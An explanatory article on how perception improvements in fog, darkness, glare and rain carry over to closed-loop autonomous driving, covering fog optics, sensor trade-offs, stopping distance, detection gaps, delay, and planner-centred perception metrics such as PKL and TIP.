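# Closed-loop autonomous driving in poor visibility: how gains in perception carry over to control

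## What are degraded visibility and closed-loop driving?

An automated car repeats a cycle many times a second. Cameras and other sensors record the scene, software identifies what is there, other software chooses a path, and motors turn the wheels and apply the brakes. The sensors then record the scene again from a slightly different place. Degraded visibility is any condition that impairs the sensing, such as fog, rain, snow, darkness, glare or dirt on a lens. In closed-loop driving the whole cycle runs, so what the car did a moment ago affects what its sensors receive now.

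Research on bad visibility has mostly concentrated on perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into objects, lanes and free space. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ObsDriveBench* that most of this work leaves the effect of bad weather on later decisions largely unexplored. A detector that finds more pedestrians in fog does not necessarily make the car drive better, because braking also depends on the rest of the cycle. Carry-over is the extent to which an improvement in perception improves closed-loop driving. It can be zero, because a team can raise a perception score, or bring the planned path closer to a human driver's on recorded data, without the car driving any better.

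### The driving loop, in stages or in one network

A modular stack splits the driving cycle into stages. Perception produces a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that this design is appealing because each stage has a clear technical objective and its failures are relatively easy to interpret. The weak points are the interfaces between stages. Engineers may tune perception on detection scores that have little to do with planning, and the planner may work from a late or simplified summary that omits information the sensors delivered. For example, if a detector gives a dim shape in the fog a confidence of 0.3 and the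 interface passes on only objects above 0.5, the planner receives no information about it.

An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to steering and speed commands. The modern reference point is a network from the chip maker NVIDIA that turns the image from one front camera into a steering command. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained it on about 72 hours of human driving, some of it in fog, snow and rain, at night, and with low sunlight scattering off the windscreen. The driver's steering angle was the only training signal, with no labels for lanes or road edges. They argued that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because these are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving.

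According to Guan and colleagues, many current end-to-end models still produce recognisable intermediate outputs, such as a bird's-eye map of the surroundings or a list of objects, but all their parts are trained towards the final plan. This eases the interface problem, but engineers can have trouble finding which component is responsible when the car does something wrong. The network may also learn to rely on the car's own speed and route and make little use of the images. Such a model could appear robust in tests on recorded drives, because its planned path would barely change even if fog hid much of the view.

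### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the driving system on recorded data, so its output has no effect on later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the system's commands move a real or simulated car, which changes what the system senses next.

If a system steers a tenth of a degree too far towards the kerb while it is being tested on a recording, the error stays at a tenth of a degree, because every new frame shows the car where the human driver kept it, in the middle of the lane. On a road, the same steering angle puts a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres on an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres. At 50 km/h, the car has moved 6 centimetres sideways after one second, 24 after two and 96 after four. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it reaches the kerb in just under four seconds.

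That arithmetic assumes that the system never corrects itself. A decent system would detect that the lane had shifted in the image and steer back, so the constant bias would move the car a few centimetres within its lane. The size of the error therefore matters less than whether the system can recover from it, and a recording cannot show recovery. The form of the error matters too. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that random frame-to-frame errors may only make the car oscillate slightly around its path, whereas a consistent bias in one direction ends in a crash if it lasts. Both can produce the same average error on a recording.

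A network trained to copy human drivers has difficulty recovering when it drifts towards the kerb, because people seldom drift that way and its training data therefore contain few examples of getting back. Bojarski and colleagues found early on that with only the human driver's data, "the car will slowly drift off the road". They added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, used software to shift and rotate them further, and paired each with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. The problem has persisted despite this remedy. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in which the experimenters overrode an imitation-trained system for 300 milliseconds at a time with a 30-degree steering command. The system recovered from the first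 disturbance but hit the guardrail after the second. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, still starts from the problem that errors compound once the car leaves the states that the human driver visited.

Small errors can also compound over time, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls a "snowball effect". A deviation that is harmless over a four-second recorded clip can make the car miss a green light on a route of several minutes, after which it meets different traffic. Other drivers also react to the car in a closed loop, which recorded drivers cannot do. For these reasons, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, though it grants that open-loop tests need few resources, are reproducible and are good at measuring how closely a model fits the recorded path.

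A failure during a closed-loop test on a real road can kill someone. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one widely used closed-loop test, safety confines the closed-loop evaluation of end-to-end models to simulation. NVIDIA's 2016 car was an exception. It drove on public roads in New Jersey and steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. NVIDIA first tested the system in a simulator, which took recorded video and warped each new frame to show what the camera would have captured had the network been steering. A simulated human took over whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Recorded images can therefore be used in a closed-loop test, provided that the system's commands change the next image.

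### What each condition does to the signal

Fog has the neatest mathematics. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, gives the brightness of each pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−b·d).

I is the brightness that the camera records, and J is the brightness that it would record in clear air. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through the fog to the lens. A is the atmospheric light, the glow of the fog as its droplets scatter daylight towards the camera. d is the distance to the object in metres, and b is the attenuation coefficient, in inverse metres, which is larger for thicker fog. As distance increases, the object's light fades exponentially and the fog's glow replaces it. Fog adds the same glow to two points at the same distance, so the glow cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the contrast between them is t times what it would be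 in clear air.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05. Solving exp(−b·d) = 0.05 gives d = ln(20)/b, or about 3/b (Mohamed and Huang, 2026, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*). Fog officially begins when visibility drops below one kilometre, which makes b at least 0.003. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes, uses b values of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 for light, moderate and dense fog, giving visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. In moderate fog, a car keeps 55% of its contrast at 20 metres, 22% at 50 metres and 5% at 100 metres. Distant objects lose the most contrast, and a fast car needs to detect them early because of its long stopping distance.

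The model's limits matter to anyone who trains or tests on synthetic fog. It assumes that the fog is uniform and that A is the same across the whole image. According to *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), the second assumption generally holds only in daytime; at night the glow comes from headlamps and street lamps and varies from place to place. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) notes that the model doesn't apply in rain or snow, because their particles are too uneven in space and time.

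In the dark, a camera collects few photons, which makes its images noisy. Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that collects N of them on average fluctuates by about the square root of N. The noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Brightening the image amplifies the noise too. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves, and at 50 km/h a car travels 46 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five general-purpose detectors on images of a stop sign, most of them from CARLA. They found that fog and a low sun, both of which dim the scene, did the most harm, and that the harm grew with distance to the sign.

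Glare is the opposite problem, in which too much light reaches the sensor. A pixel can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full it outputs its maximum value however much brighter the light gets. A pedestrian in front of a low sun may fall in a patch of the image where every pixel is at that maximum, and no processing of that single frame can recover the outline because the camera never recorded it. Light scattered inside the lens or on the windscreen also reduces contrast in the rest of the image.

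Raindrops and snowflakes move during the exposure and appear as streaks or pale blobs in front of the scene, in different places in each frame. Rain and snow also change the scene itself. A wet road reflects headlights and traffic lights, and snow covers lane markings so that even a perfect camera could not detect them.

Dirt or a water drop on the lens is too close to be in focus, and it blurs or hides the same region of the image frame after frame. Driving closer to an object in fog raises its contrast because there is less fog in between, but an object behind a smear stays blurred or hidden until it moves into a clean part of the view.

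### Cameras, lidar and radar

All of these conditions degrade camera images, because an ordinary camera depends on external light. The images lose contrast in fog, become noisy in the dark, saturate in glare, and show streaks and smears. Cameras are still central to most systems because they capture the colour needed to tell a red light from a green one and the fine detail needed to read a sign.

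Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. It supplies its own light, so darkness has almost no effect on it. Fog weakens its signal considerably because the light crosses the fog twice. A fraction exp(−b·d) survives each crossing, which leaves exp(−2b·d) after the round trip. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car 50 metres away returns 5% of its clear-air echo, while 22% of its light reaches a camera. These percentages alone don't determine which sensor has the longer range, because the light reaching the camera is mixed with the veil, while a lidar can often use arrival times to separate the echo of droplets at 5 metres from that of a car at 50. When the droplets' echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar in the model that Mohamed and Huang use registers a phantom point in the empty air near the lidar instead of a point on the object. Rain and snow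 scatter the pulses in a similar way, making returns sparse and unstable, and dirt on the sensor's window blocks the pulses.

Radar sends out radio waves, which fog hardly affects. Car radar works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 4 millimetres, and fog droplets are only 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres across, so the waves pass through with negligible loss. Darkness and glare don't affect radar either. Panwar and colleagues relied on this physics and left the radar data in their foggy scenes unaltered. That is reasonable, but it means that any benefit of radar in those scenes rests partly on an assumption. The reasoning also applies only to fog. Raindrops are a millimetre or more across, which is large enough relative to the wavelength for heavy rain to weaken the signal. In any weather, radar measures distance and speed well but shape poorly, so a radar alone may struggle to tell a stalled car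 from a metal sign beside the lane.

### Scores and operating limits

Papers usually summarize a detector's quality by its mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true object of that class by more than a set amount. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for keeping a box usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over classes, such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in some papers. mAP doesn't account for where an object is relative to the car's path, so a van parked across the street counts as much as one stopped in the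 lane ahead.

The driving score measures closed-loop driving in simulation. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define it for each route as R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor equal to 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients). Hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to the sum, hitting a vehicle 0.70 and running a red light 0.40. For a car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light:

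P = 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476

Driving score = 80 × 0.476 = 38.1

Many published scores follow an older formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a factor, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, so the same drive scores 80 × 0.42 = 33.6. Under this formula, a car that hit another vehicle in every fifth of the route would score 12 after the first fifth, 14.4 after the second and only 7.8 at the end, so its developers could get a higher score by making it stop early. Participants noticed this, and CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 for that reason. Under the new formula, the same car's score rises from 11.8 after the first fifth to 22.2 at the end. CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions.

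Neither version adjusts for visibility. If a car slows down in dense fog and the simulated traffic around it does not, the car loses points for failing to keep up. If it takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, the run ends. Caution that a safety engineer would want can therefore lower the score.

On real roads, the developer decides in advance where such caution applies. The operational design domain is the set of road, weather, light and speed conditions in which a system is meant to drive. For example, a city shuttle's domain might be mapped streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not snow, with visibility above 150 metres, which corresponds to b below 0.02. The visibility limit needs a number because "fog" can mean anything from a kilometre of visibility down to a few metres. All-day perception means perception that meets its requirements in daylight, at dusk, at night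 and in the domain's weather. A developer can achieve it by improving the sensors and software or by narrowing the domain.

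## How does a perception error become a driving error?

Fog, darkness and dirt shorten the distance at which a car detects an obstacle, and the car needs distance to stop. Detection range, D, is the distance at which the system first detects a given object reliably enough for the planner to act on it. From that moment the car keeps its speed v for a total delay T, while the computers process the image, plan a response and apply the brakes. That takes up vT metres. Braking at a deceleration a takes another v²/(2a). The sum is the stopping distance, and the car can stop in time only if

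D ≥ vT + v²/(2a).

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same condition and requires D to be the distance at which the system always detects an obstacle. An obstacle could be just beyond that distance, so a car that goes faster than the condition allows depends on the road being empty. The maximum speed under this condition is v = √(a²T² + 2aD) − aT.

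### What ten extra metres are worth

In moderate fog with b at 0.03 per metre, contrast falls with distance as exp(−b·d). A detector that needs 30% of the clear-air contrast has a range of ln(1/0.30)/0.03, or about 40 metres. An improved detector that needs only 22% has a range of about 50 metres. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, the highest safe speed rises from about 69 to 78 km/h.

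A car's deceleration cannot exceed the friction coefficient between tyre and road times gravity. Vassilev and colleagues give coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, so a car on a wet road might brake at only 3 m/s². At that deceleration, the improved detector raises the highest safe speed from about 51 to 57 km/h. Extra computing time also reduces the gain. If the improvement adds 0.2 seconds to the delay, the highest safe speed on a dry road drops from 78 to about 74 km/h, and an extra half-second would cancel the gain.

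Often the speed limit and the surrounding traffic fix the speed. The same formula then gives the outcome for an obstacle in the lane:

| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Detected at 40 m | Detected at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 23 m | stops | stops |
| 72 km/h, dry | 43 m | hits at 23 km/h | stops |
| 90 km/h, dry | 65 m | hits at 62 km/h | hits at 48 km/h |
| 50 km/h, wet | 39 m | stops | stops |
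| 72 km/h, wet | 77 m | hits at 53 km/h | hits at 46 km/h |

Better perception prevents a crash only when it lets the car stop in time and the car otherwise couldn't. At 50 km/h the extra ten metres make no difference, because the car could already stop. At 72 km/h on a dry road they prevent the crash. At 90 km/h the car crashes with either detector, but it hits at a lower speed with the better one, which matters a great deal for how badly people are hurt. A test that counted only collisions would find a benefit in just one of the five rows.

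The threshold also depends on the object. If a pedestrian in dark clothes has half the clear-air contrast of the obstacle in the table, and each detector needs the same absolute contrast for both objects, then the old detector needs 60% of the pedestrian's contrast to survive the fog and the improved one needs 44%. They therefore detect the pedestrian at 17 and 27 metres. The gain is again ten metres, but here, at 50 km/h on a dry road, it lets the car stop in time instead of hitting the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

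A car can sometimes steer around an obstacle instead of braking. At high speed, swerving takes less distance, because swerving distance grows roughly in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed. In *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022), an account of driverless racing, the range needed for a swerve levelled off at about 100 metres above 200 km/h, and processing delay added about 17 metres. On a foggy public road, the car would also have to detect that the next lane was clear.

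### Objects that flicker

The calculation so far treats detection as a single event, but a detector processes frame after frame, and an object near the limit of its range may appear in one frame and be missing from the next. The car can tolerate some misses if it has distance to spare. With the improved detector on a dry road, the spare distance equals 1.9 seconds of driving at 50 km/h but only a third of a second at 72 km/h. At ten frames a second, that is 19 frames at the lower speed and 3 at the higher.

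If each frame were an independent trial, three frames would usually be enough to detect an object. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023), which models robots working next to people, gives the chance of missing an object in all m frames before contact as (1 − recall)^m. With a recall of 0.7 and three frames, that is 2.7%. But the assumption of independence is weakest in bad visibility. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that misses cluster in time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A grey car that blends into the fog in one frame will probably still blend in a tenth of a second later. If detection succeeded or failed in all three frames together, the chance of missing the object would be 30%.

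Most modular stacks include a tracker, which links detections across frames and keeps an object on the planner's list through short gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes the case of a stopped car ahead. Up to eight consecutive misses do no harm, but the tracker drops the car after the ninth, and five more lead to a crash. A tracker cannot bridge longer gaps. *PaniCar* (2025) examined how flashing emergency lights disrupt detectors and found that three standard trackers failed to make up for the lost detections.

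In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) measured how gaps in detection affect driving in a closed loop. They bypassed the perception system of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and gave its planner the simulator's true list of objects with errors added. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle up to a red light while that vehicle dropped off the list at random. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of time the vehicle was listed, but only until it was listed about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps mattered far more, and the car could avoid a collision even with rare detections if the gaps were short. On that evidence, raising detection from 80% to 95% of frames would do little to help this car avoid collisions unless it also shortened the longest gaps.

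Even short gaps in detection can be dangerous for a simple controller. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated rule-based emergency braking and cruise control. Without injected errors, highway following produced no collisions. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the returning vehicle as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The errors imitated deliberate attacks, so the results don't show how often fog causes such gaps, but the controller would receive the same faulty list if fog caused one.

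A tracker can also lose an object's history even when the detector finds the object in every frame. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated this with a pedestrian crossing the road. As the probability of losing the track approached one half, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict the crossing or brake. Position alone is enough to justify braking for a vehicle straight ahead, but for someone approaching from the side, the planner also needs direction and speed.

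They modelled that scenario on a real crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road on the night of 18 March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was doing 71 km/h and had nearly 110 metres left, more than twice its stopping distance. But the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it discarded the tracking history at every change. It predicted that the object would stay still or continue along the neighbouring lane, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down while a television show streamed on a phone. A steadier classification could have helped, but a longer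 detection range would probably have made little difference. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

### False detections and wrong positions

The Tempe car's software also suppressed braking for one second after recognising an emergency, because Uber worried that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres. In the fog example, an extra second of delay would lower the improved detector's highest safe speed from 78 to about 62 km/h, below the old detector's 69 km/h without that delay.

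Uber's worry was reasonable. Ganiuly and colleagues inserted phantom obstacles into their highway scenario and triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. Sudden braking in traffic can cause a rear-end collision, and headway fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the affected runs. Bad visibility can produce phantoms directly, as fog does in lidar data. Engineers can also produce them by accident if they lower a detector's confidence threshold to detect faint pedestrians.

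Filtering over time removes many of these. In *LSRE* (2025), a system that flags risky situations, such a filter cut false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames during 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving. Most of the phantoms that caused braking in Ganiuly and colleagues' runs lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so ignoring anything briefer would have removed them. This rule would also delay the response to real obstacles by 0.3 seconds, which in the fog example lowers the highest safe speed from 78 to about 73 km/h. A perception improvement that makes detections steadier could therefore help even without extending the range, because engineers could shorten the filter.

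Random errors in position do less damage than consistent ones. Piazzoni and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees of bearing, and found no major effect on how safely the car passed a crossing pedestrian. They also tested a pedestrian standing in the road, but the planner failed that test even with perfect positions, so it could not show whether noise had an effect. When Ganiuly and colleagues made every obstacle appear 20% too far away, the car began braking half a second late on average in the highway scenario.

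As with steering, a bias probably does more harm than random error because it does not cancel out from frame to frame. In the fog example at 72 km/h, a planner that leaves braking until the last moment needs 43 metres to stop. With a 20% overestimate of distance, it would start to respond when the obstacle was really 36 metres away and hit it at about 34 km/h, so the ten-metre gain in range would be wasted. With the same bias, a planner that began to slow at first detection would have more room to stop.

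### Delay

Researchers often report a network's computing time, but T also includes the time to move data into the computer and get the finished plan out. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested large driving models on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The best-scoring model met the deadline on computing time alone, but the median delay from newest image to finished plan was 1.5 seconds. Trackers add to the delay if they need several frames to confirm an object. *Zhuyi* (2022), a method for calculating how much delay a car can tolerate for each object around it, includes this confirmation time.

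Occasional long delays matter more than the average delay. *COLA* (2023) cites figures for commercial automated vehicles travelling at 5.6 metres per second (about 20 km/h). With an average delay of 164 milliseconds, such a vehicle can avoid an obstacle 5 metres away. When the delay reaches 740 milliseconds, the obstacle must be at least 8.3 metres away for the vehicle to avoid it.

Delay can also make a car's steering unstable on an empty road. If the image is old, the software keeps correcting after the car has returned to the centre of the lane, so the car overshoots and weaves. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran a camera-based lane-keeping controller 180 times in CARLA at 30 km/h. With 150 milliseconds of image delay it completed every route, and with 225 milliseconds it completed fewer than half, although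 the car travels only about 60 centimetres in the extra 75 milliseconds. The tolerable delay varies between systems. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a simulated miniature car stayed on its route even with 300 milliseconds of added delay, although its error on the hardest route grew from 2.5 to about 12 centimetres.

Recent end-to-end models are also sensitive to delay. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) delayed its model's commands on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The driving score was 80.3 with no delay, 75.6 at 100 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at 1,000. The model made each new decision only after the previous command took effect, so longer delays also meant fewer decisions per second.

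In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) varied how often a single trained model issued new commands. Raising the rate from 10 to 20 times a second increased route completion from 82% to 94% and cut red-light violations by a third. The driving score barely changed, because the car got further, met more traffic and incurred more penalties.

Simulators often pause while the model computes, which hides the effect of its delay on driving. *DriveWLA* (2026) reports that its model's score over 436 scenarios fell from 41.5 to 29.4 when the simulator kept running. In a paused simulator, a slow detector that works well in fog would not be penalized for its delay, so its perception gains would seem to carry over to control more than they do. Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2021) built a driving platform, *Pylot*, to study this trade-off between accuracy and delay. Their case studies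 suggest that the best choice of component depends on the driving situation. This fits the fog example, where the car has time for a slower, more accurate detector at 50 km/h but not at 78 km/h.

### Speed and delay in a small end-to-end car

Slowing down in fog helps a car meet the stopping condition, but it can cause problems for a network that has learned to steer only at higher speeds. *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving* (Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild, 2023) demonstrated this with one-tenth-scale cars on a 17-metre track, 70 to 80 centimetres wide. Each car had a front camera and a small onboard computer. A network controlled the steering, while a person set the throttle.

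Their argument begins with the distance that the car covers during the delay, which is delay times speed. To turn at the right place, a driver has to begin the command that many metres earlier. The same view of a bend therefore calls for different steering at different speeds, and a network that copies recorded steering learns the timing that suits the speed of the recordings. They trained some networks on slow laps of about 24 seconds and others on fast laps of about 15 seconds, using either one frame or three frames as input. Then they counted collisions with the walls over ten laps:

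| Input and training speed | Crashes when driven slowly | Crashes when driven fast |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, slow | 0 | 10 |
| One frame, fast | 16 | 2 |
| Three frames, slow | 0 | 20 |
| Three frames, fast | 19 | 8 |

Networks trained on slow laps turned too late at high speed and hit the outer wall, while those trained on fast laps turned too early at low speed and hit the inner wall. Open-loop tests barely revealed the second problem. The three-frame network trained on fast laps had nearly the same average steering error on fast recordings (0.0612) as on slow ones (0.0614), yet it crashed more than twice as often when driven slowly.

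A separate experiment added delay. A skilled human driver recorded training laps averaging 8.3 seconds, and the experimenters looked for the fastest speed at which the trained network could lap safely. Its fastest safe lap took 8.5 seconds with its natural computing delay of 24 milliseconds, and 8.6 seconds with a delay of 49 milliseconds. At 74 milliseconds the time rose to 10.1 seconds, slower than any of the training laps, and at 124 milliseconds it reached 12.5 seconds. Correcting lens distortion and enhancing contrast before the image entered the network was enough to push the delay on this computer past 74 milliseconds, so processing meant to make images clearer could make the car drive worse.

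Tampuu and colleagues also found a simple way to compensate for delay. They paired each training image with the steering command that the human gave slightly later, so that the network's output would suit the moment when the car could act on it. With a shift of 100 milliseconds, the safe lap time at 74 milliseconds of delay fell from 10.1 to 8.5 seconds. But the shift has to match the delay. At the natural delay of 24 milliseconds, the same network could not complete a clean lap at any speed.

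It is uncertain how far the results apply to full-size cars. The added delay also reduced the number of decisions per second, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Many current models also output a path instead of a steering angle. Tampuu and colleagues expect speed changes and delay to affect these models less, because the right path through a bend changes little with speed and a controller can allow for the distance covered during computing. But a steering network trained only on fog at normal speeds may need retraining before it can safely drive through fog slowly.

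### Steering errors that lead to unfamiliar views

Poor visibility can also trigger the compounding errors that affect networks trained to imitate human drivers. A smear over the left lane marking is more likely to do this than noise in a dark image, because the smear may push the steering in the same direction in every frame. Tampuu and colleagues point out that ordinary training hardly penalises small errors that persist in one direction, because it scores each image separately.

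Fog makes recovery harder because most training datasets contain few views in fog, and even fewer from the edge of the lane. The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents as a direct answer to the problem. The trained network drives, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the correct action, and the network trains again on the enlarged dataset. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) notes the drawback that an unproven network has to control the vehicle during data collection. Its method allows this only for networks that have passed a mathematical stability check.

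Small errors do not always grow. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes an imitation-trained network that left the lane, steered back and carried on, although its training data contained no demonstrations of recovery, only recordings that started up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off the ideal position. These observations were informal and gave no success rate, but the paper proposes a test to measure one. The car starts at a chosen offset and counts as recovered if, within five seconds, it comes within half a metre and 5 degrees of the lane centre and stays there for a second. Running the test in clear air and again in fog would show how much the ability to recover depends on visibility.

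## Do perception scores predict how well a car drives?

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that testing a single detector over 36 simulated routes took three days on one graphics card, while computing its detection scores from the logs took about four minutes. Because scores are so much faster to compute, most teams use them to guide improvements to perception and test the driving later. This is sensible as long as the driving gets better when the score goes up.

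Two scores are standard. One is mAP. The other is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which takes its name from a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Half of it is mAP and half measures how well the detector describes the objects it finds:

NDS = ½ · mAP + ½ · (1 − e)

Here e is the average of five errors, each capped at 1. They measure position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked. A detector with an mAP of 0.50 and an average error of 0.40 gets an NDS of 0.55. NDS counts a predicted box as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, measured along the ground, regardless of how much the predicted and true boxes overlap.

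Like mAP, NDS doesn't depend on whether an object affects how the car should drive. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) deleted five vehicles from each scene and found that NDS stayed roughly the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an error can also matter less than it seems, because in a closed loop the planner may make up for the error when it runs again.

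### Comparing plans instead of boxes

Philion and colleagues proposed weighting perception errors by their effect on a planner. They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. The planner takes a map and the bounding boxes of surrounding objects over the past two seconds. For each quarter-second step over roughly the next four seconds, it predicts the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre cell of a grid.

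To score a detector on a scene, they run this planner on the boxes that human annotators drew and again on the detector's boxes. The metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

PKL = Σ_Δ Σ_x P_Δ(x) · ln( P_Δ(x) / Q_Δ(x) )

P_Δ(x) is the probability that the car is in cell x after time Δ when the planner is given the true objects, and Q_Δ(x) is the same probability when it is given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

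A simple example with one time step and two cells shows how PKL works. A lorry has stopped in the lane, and the car will either stop behind it or drive on. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a probability of 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the lorry, these become 20% and 80%, and PKL is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If the detector instead misses a car parked in a side street, recall falls by the same amount, but the probabilities might only move to 89% and 11%, for a PKL of 0.0005.

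Philion and colleagues picked 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS gave opposite rankings of two sets of errors, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers' choice matched PKL's ranking. This is decent support for the idea that context matters, though some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and the test involved no driving. PKL is also an open-loop metric, so it doesn't account for recovery through re-planning.

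### Measuring what the change costs

In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) argue against PKL on the grounds that the size of a change in plan doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A phantom traffic cone might send the car on a wide but safe detour, while a small error in the perceived position of a real cone might make the car swerve slightly and hit it. Passing an obstacle on the left or on the right gives very different paths that may be equally good.

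Their alternative, named TIP after the paper's title, applies to planners that assign a utility to each possible action. Take the action a* that is best given the true objects, and any other action a. The preference for a* is the expected utility of a* minus that of a. TIP computes this preference with the detected objects, subtracts the preference with the true ones, and keeps the worst result over all alternatives:

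TIP = min_a [ preference(detected) − preference(true) ]

In one of their examples, a car two metres wide approaches a cone two to three metres to the side of the car's centre line. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5 and driving past 0, so driving on is better than braking by 5. If the detector puts the cone within a metre of the centre line, braking looks better by 5, and TIP is −10.

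The formula measures how strongly an error influences the planner, which isn't quite the same as the utility lost through the car's resulting action. Suppose the obstacle is a pedestrian and a collision has a utility of −100. The formula gives −100 both when the detector wrongly places the pedestrian in the car's path and when it wrongly places a pedestrian who is in the path off to the side. The first mistake causes an unnecessary hard stop, which loses 5 units of utility. The second causes a collision, which loses 95 more units than braking would have.

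TIP handles stopping distance well. Li and Yang simulated a car that fails to detect an obstacle ahead while travelling at 14 m/s. Braking at its limit of 4 m/s², the car needs about 30 metres to stop. PKL rated the miss as worse the nearer the obstacle was. TIP rated it worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. Raising the braking limit to 6 m/s² cut the stopping distance to about 20 metres, which changed the distances at which a miss mattered even though perception stayed the same.

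Li and Yang accept that all planner-centred metrics depend on the planner in this way. In their view, a team must verify the planner before using it to judge perception, and may compare scores only from the same planner. This limits the metrics' usefulness in bad visibility, because a planner that slows down in fog needs less detection range than one that keeps its speed, and the two could rank the same pair of detectors differently.

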